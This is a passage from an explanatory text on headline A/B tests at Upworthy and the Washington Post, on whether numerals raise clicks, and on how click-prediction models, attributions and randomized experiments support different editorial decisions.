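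The archive of these tests holds 32,487 tests and more than eight million clicks, but a single test shows little about any one feature. *LOLA* gives an example with three headlines for a story about fracking. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 views, or 0.56%. "How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes" got 19 from 2,639, or 0.72%. The winning headline, about Yoko Ono, got 34 from 2,734, or 1.24%.

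The second headline is the only one with a numeral, but it also addresses the reader and promises instructions. Its lead of four clicks over the first could also easily be chance. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of one feature therefore have to combine thousands of tests and adjust for the other differences in wording.

Banerjee and Urminsky (2021), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, did this for 36 properties of headlines, from the use of numbers to emotional intensity. They warned in an early draft, which covered 3,346 tests, that the final results were likely to differ. Earlier research had clearly predicted whether 21 of the properties would increase clicks, but only seven of those 21 estimated effects had the predicted sign. For example, headlines that were longer and harder to read did better, while those that asked questions or offered to teach something did worse.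 Numbers were among the seven and had a positive effect, although one of the two stricter analyses in the draft dropped them. In the published version, they also conclude that wording matters, but that past research and industry advice are not always a good guide to the direction of an effect.

A larger study, *News is better "24/7" than "twenty-four/seven"*, reports that including at least one numeral in a headline increased clicks by 5.2% at Upworthy and 3.6% at the *Washington Post*, after adjusting for other features known to matter. The *Post* data cover 7,371 tests. These are apparently the same tests that *Reading dies in complexity* describes, which ran between March 2021 and December 2022.

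So numerals in real headlines probably do have a small effect, unlike those in the invented example. The increases are relative, and Upworthy's average click rate was about 1.5%, so a 5.2% increase means about eight more clicks per 10,000 views. In the invented records, headlines with numerals got 50% more clicks than those without. An editor who compares real headlines without an experiment could see a similarly large gap and attribute all of it to numerals, even though adding one might have only a tiny effect.

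The study also ran an experiment with 765 participants, varying only how a headline expressed a quantity. People chose headlines with "3" more often than headlines with "three" or "several". Since "3" and "three" give the same information, the effect seems to come from the digit itself. Using different fonts to make the written-out words stand out did not produce the same effect, so the digit doesn't seem to work just by attracting attention. The experiment gives an editor better evidence than any score from a click model because it shows which change to make.

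The Upworthy figure may be affected by a randomization fault that the archive's creators reported in a 2024 correction. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* leaves out all tests created between late June 2013 and early January 2014 because of this fault. The numerals study seems to have included those months, since its 105,551 Upworthy headlines match the size of the archive's entire confirmatory set. The fault probably doesn't explain the result, though. The *Post* tests showed a result in the same direction, and *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* found that headlines with digits tended to win in Upworthy tests from October 2014 onward, after the fault had ended.

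### How well wording predicts clicks

A real effect can still matter little for any particular headline. In *Anticipating Attention*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021) trained a model on 140,918 headline tests from 293 news sites. When a test had two headlines, the model picked the winner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Publishers in the study ran some tests more than once with the same set of headlines. When there were two headlines, the same one won every time in only 74% of cases. The repeats took place at different times and sometimes on different sites, so the winner depended partly on who was reading and what else was happening, which a model given only the words cannot predict.

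Hagar and colleagues gave their model a feature that recorded whether a headline contained a number or a comparison such as "bigger", but their selection procedure discarded it. This need not contradict the numerals study, because the model also had 300 numbers that summarised each headline's meaning, and these may have contained the same information. A model can leave out a feature that has an effect if another feature makes it redundant, just as it can rely on advertising that has no effect.

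Newer models do much better on Upworthy's headlines. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on the click data picked the better of two headlines 86.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had no training on these data. The pairs all came from one publisher and had a clear difference in click rates. Picking the best of all the headlines in a test, about four on average, was harder. The best model succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

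The models that did not train on the clicks were also wrong about particular features. Headlines with question marks tended to lose, but the untrained version of the 8-billion-parameter model tended to choose them. Opus 5.5 correctly favored headlines without question marks, but by less than half as much as it should have. For digits, both models' preferences were in the right direction. So a team that asks a language model which features attract readers may get an answer that reverses a feature's actual effect, and the team cannot tell which answers are wrong without click data.

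Numerals contributed little to the predictions. A simple classifier's accuracy on headlines with digits fell only from 75.5% to 73.4% when the researchers removed every pair that contained a digit from the training data.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

A finding such as "the model relies on numerals" can inform several decisions, and evidence that is enough for one may be useless for another.

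| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Repair the model or its training data | An edit test showing that the model uses the cue, and a reason to think that the cue will fail where the model will be in use |
| Change the headlines or the product | An experiment on real users or, failing that, an estimate from past data that adjusts for confounders |
| Tell someone why the model made a decision | A faithful explanation of that particular decision, checked by editing that input |

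Whether the invented click model needs repair depends on how the publisher uses it. If it forecasts next month's traffic, numerals are a helpful cue and should stay. They are a spurious cue for choosing between two headlines for the same article, because the type of article is the same whichever headline runs. The team can establish this without an experiment on readers if it knows that the model responds to numerals and that the pattern in the training data came from differences between articles.

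For this second job, *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* describes a suitable way to train the model. It predicts the click rate of headline $j$ for article $i$ as

$$r_{ij} = \sigma\big(\alpha_i + \ell(h_{ij})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\alpha_i$ is the article's own appeal and $\ell(h_{ij})$ is the model's score for the headline. Suppose that the publisher in the example had tested headlines with and without numerals for each article. The difference between guides and news would then go into $\alpha_i$, and $\ell$ would learn that numerals make no difference. This works only if the training data contain several headlines for the same article. With one headline per article, nothing in the data separates the headline's appeal from the article's.

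**Changing the headlines.** To decide whether to add numerals, the publisher should write two versions of each headline that differ only in the numeral, such as "7 photos of the storm" and "Some photos of the storm", and show them to random groups of readers. The main difficulty is the number of readers this takes. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two click rates near $p$, each version needs roughly

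$$n = \frac{16\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

views. With a click rate of 1.5% and the 5.2% increase found at Upworthy, $d$ is about 0.0008 and $n$ is about 380,000. A typical version of a headline at Upworthy got about 3,600 views, so the publisher would have to pool the results from more than 100 articles. A small site may never be able to measure an effect of this size, but then it also has little to gain from it.

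The test is worth running even though others have published results. Upworthy's readers came mostly from social media between 2013 and 2015. Facebook changed its recommendations in 2016 to reduce clickbait, a style that Upworthy had helped to develop, and readers' tastes may also have changed since then. The publisher should also decide what it wants from readers before the test starts. Numerals could bring more clicks without bringing more subscriptions, and a test that counts only clicks would not show this.

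**Explaining a decision.** Suppose the publisher uses the click model to choose stories for its home page, and a reporter asks why a story ranked low. "The model predicted fewer clicks because the headline has no numeral" may be accurate. To check, the publisher can add a numeral to that headline and see whether the ranking changes. The publisher doesn't need evidence about readers, because the question was about the model.

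But the reporter will probably take the answer as advice. Adding a numeral would raise the story's ranking without making any reader more likely to click. Other reporters would soon do the same, and the model would become less accurate, as it did when the editor added numerals to every headline. A publisher that gives such explanations should say whether a change would affect the model's decision, the readers' response or both. If it would affect only the model's decision, the publisher should fix the model before explaining it to reporters.

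These distinctions matter more when the decision is about a person. A loan applicant may want to know why a bank's model rejected them, what would get them accepted next time, and what would make them better able to repay. The bank can answer the first question with a faithful explanation of the model's decision. To answer the second, it has to change the application and run the model again. To answer the third, it needs evidence about what helps borrowers repay.

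### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Attributions are still useful to a product team that can run experiments. There are far more possible changes to a headline than anyone can test, and a model trained on past clicks can narrow them down. If a change based on an attribution doesn't work, the team has wasted one experiment, which does much less harm than adopting the change as a policy for every headline.

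In the subscription example, experiments on the model's three most important features would have shown that advertising and bug reports have no effect and that discounts help slightly. The discount result would have been useful, even though the model had suggested the opposite. A team should therefore use attributions to decide what to test, then run experiments to find the direction of each effect. It should also test some ideas that the model ranks low, since confounding and redundancy can hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

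A model's feature scores should suggest better hypotheses if it learned from randomized tests rather than ordinary records. Randomized tests separate a headline's appeal from its article's, which ordinary records mix together. The scores still aren't proof, because a headline with a numeral may differ from its rivals in other ways, as the "5 Minutes" headline did.

Language models can now do some of this work. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) presents ExperiGen, a system with two language-model agents. One proposes a hypothesis about a set of texts, such as "longer counterarguments are more persuasive". The other decides how to measure it, runs statistical tests and reports back. If longer arguments also tend to cite more sources, the next round can test whether length still matters after adjusting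 for citations.

Sengupta and colleagues also found confounding in the output of earlier systems, which linked the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" in US Congress speeches to Republican speakers. The phrase was connected with whichever party had the majority at the time, and the pattern reversed in other sessions. It predicted the party well overall because the data contained more speeches from sessions with a Republican majority. An attribution method could have correctly highlighted the phrase in a model trained on these speeches, but a person who took it for a Republican habit would have been wrong.

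Data scientists who reviewed ExperiGen's findings judged fewer than 5% to be false discoveries, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. However, most of the findings come from observational data, so unmeasured confounders remain possible. The researchers therefore also ran a randomized test with a large consumer brand, using the system's hypotheses about what makes people fill in a sign-up form, and sign-ups rose by 344%. This result has no bearing on headlines, and other teams shouldn't expect a similar increase, because one that large suggests that the original form left a lot of room for improvement.

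A hypothesis that holds up in one experiment may fail in another domain. *Words that work* describes a method for turning text from marketing experiments into hypotheses that people can test. One hypothesis was that mentioning multimedia, such as videos or GIFs, affects how much people engage with a message. Mentioning it increased engagement in one domain but reduced it in another. A team that finds a useful feature in its headlines should therefore test it again before using it in emails or advertisements.

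Predictions can also make the experiments more efficient. The algorithm in *LOLA* treats a language model's predicted click rate as if it came from a small earlier test. A prediction of 1%, for example, might count as ten clicks from 1,000 views. The algorithm then shows the most promising headlines more often and updates its estimates as real clicks come in, so a wrong prediction matters less over time. In simulations with Upworthy's data, this brought 8–9% more clicks than standard testing when there were few readers. With more readers, it brought 4–5% more clicks than relying on the language model alone.
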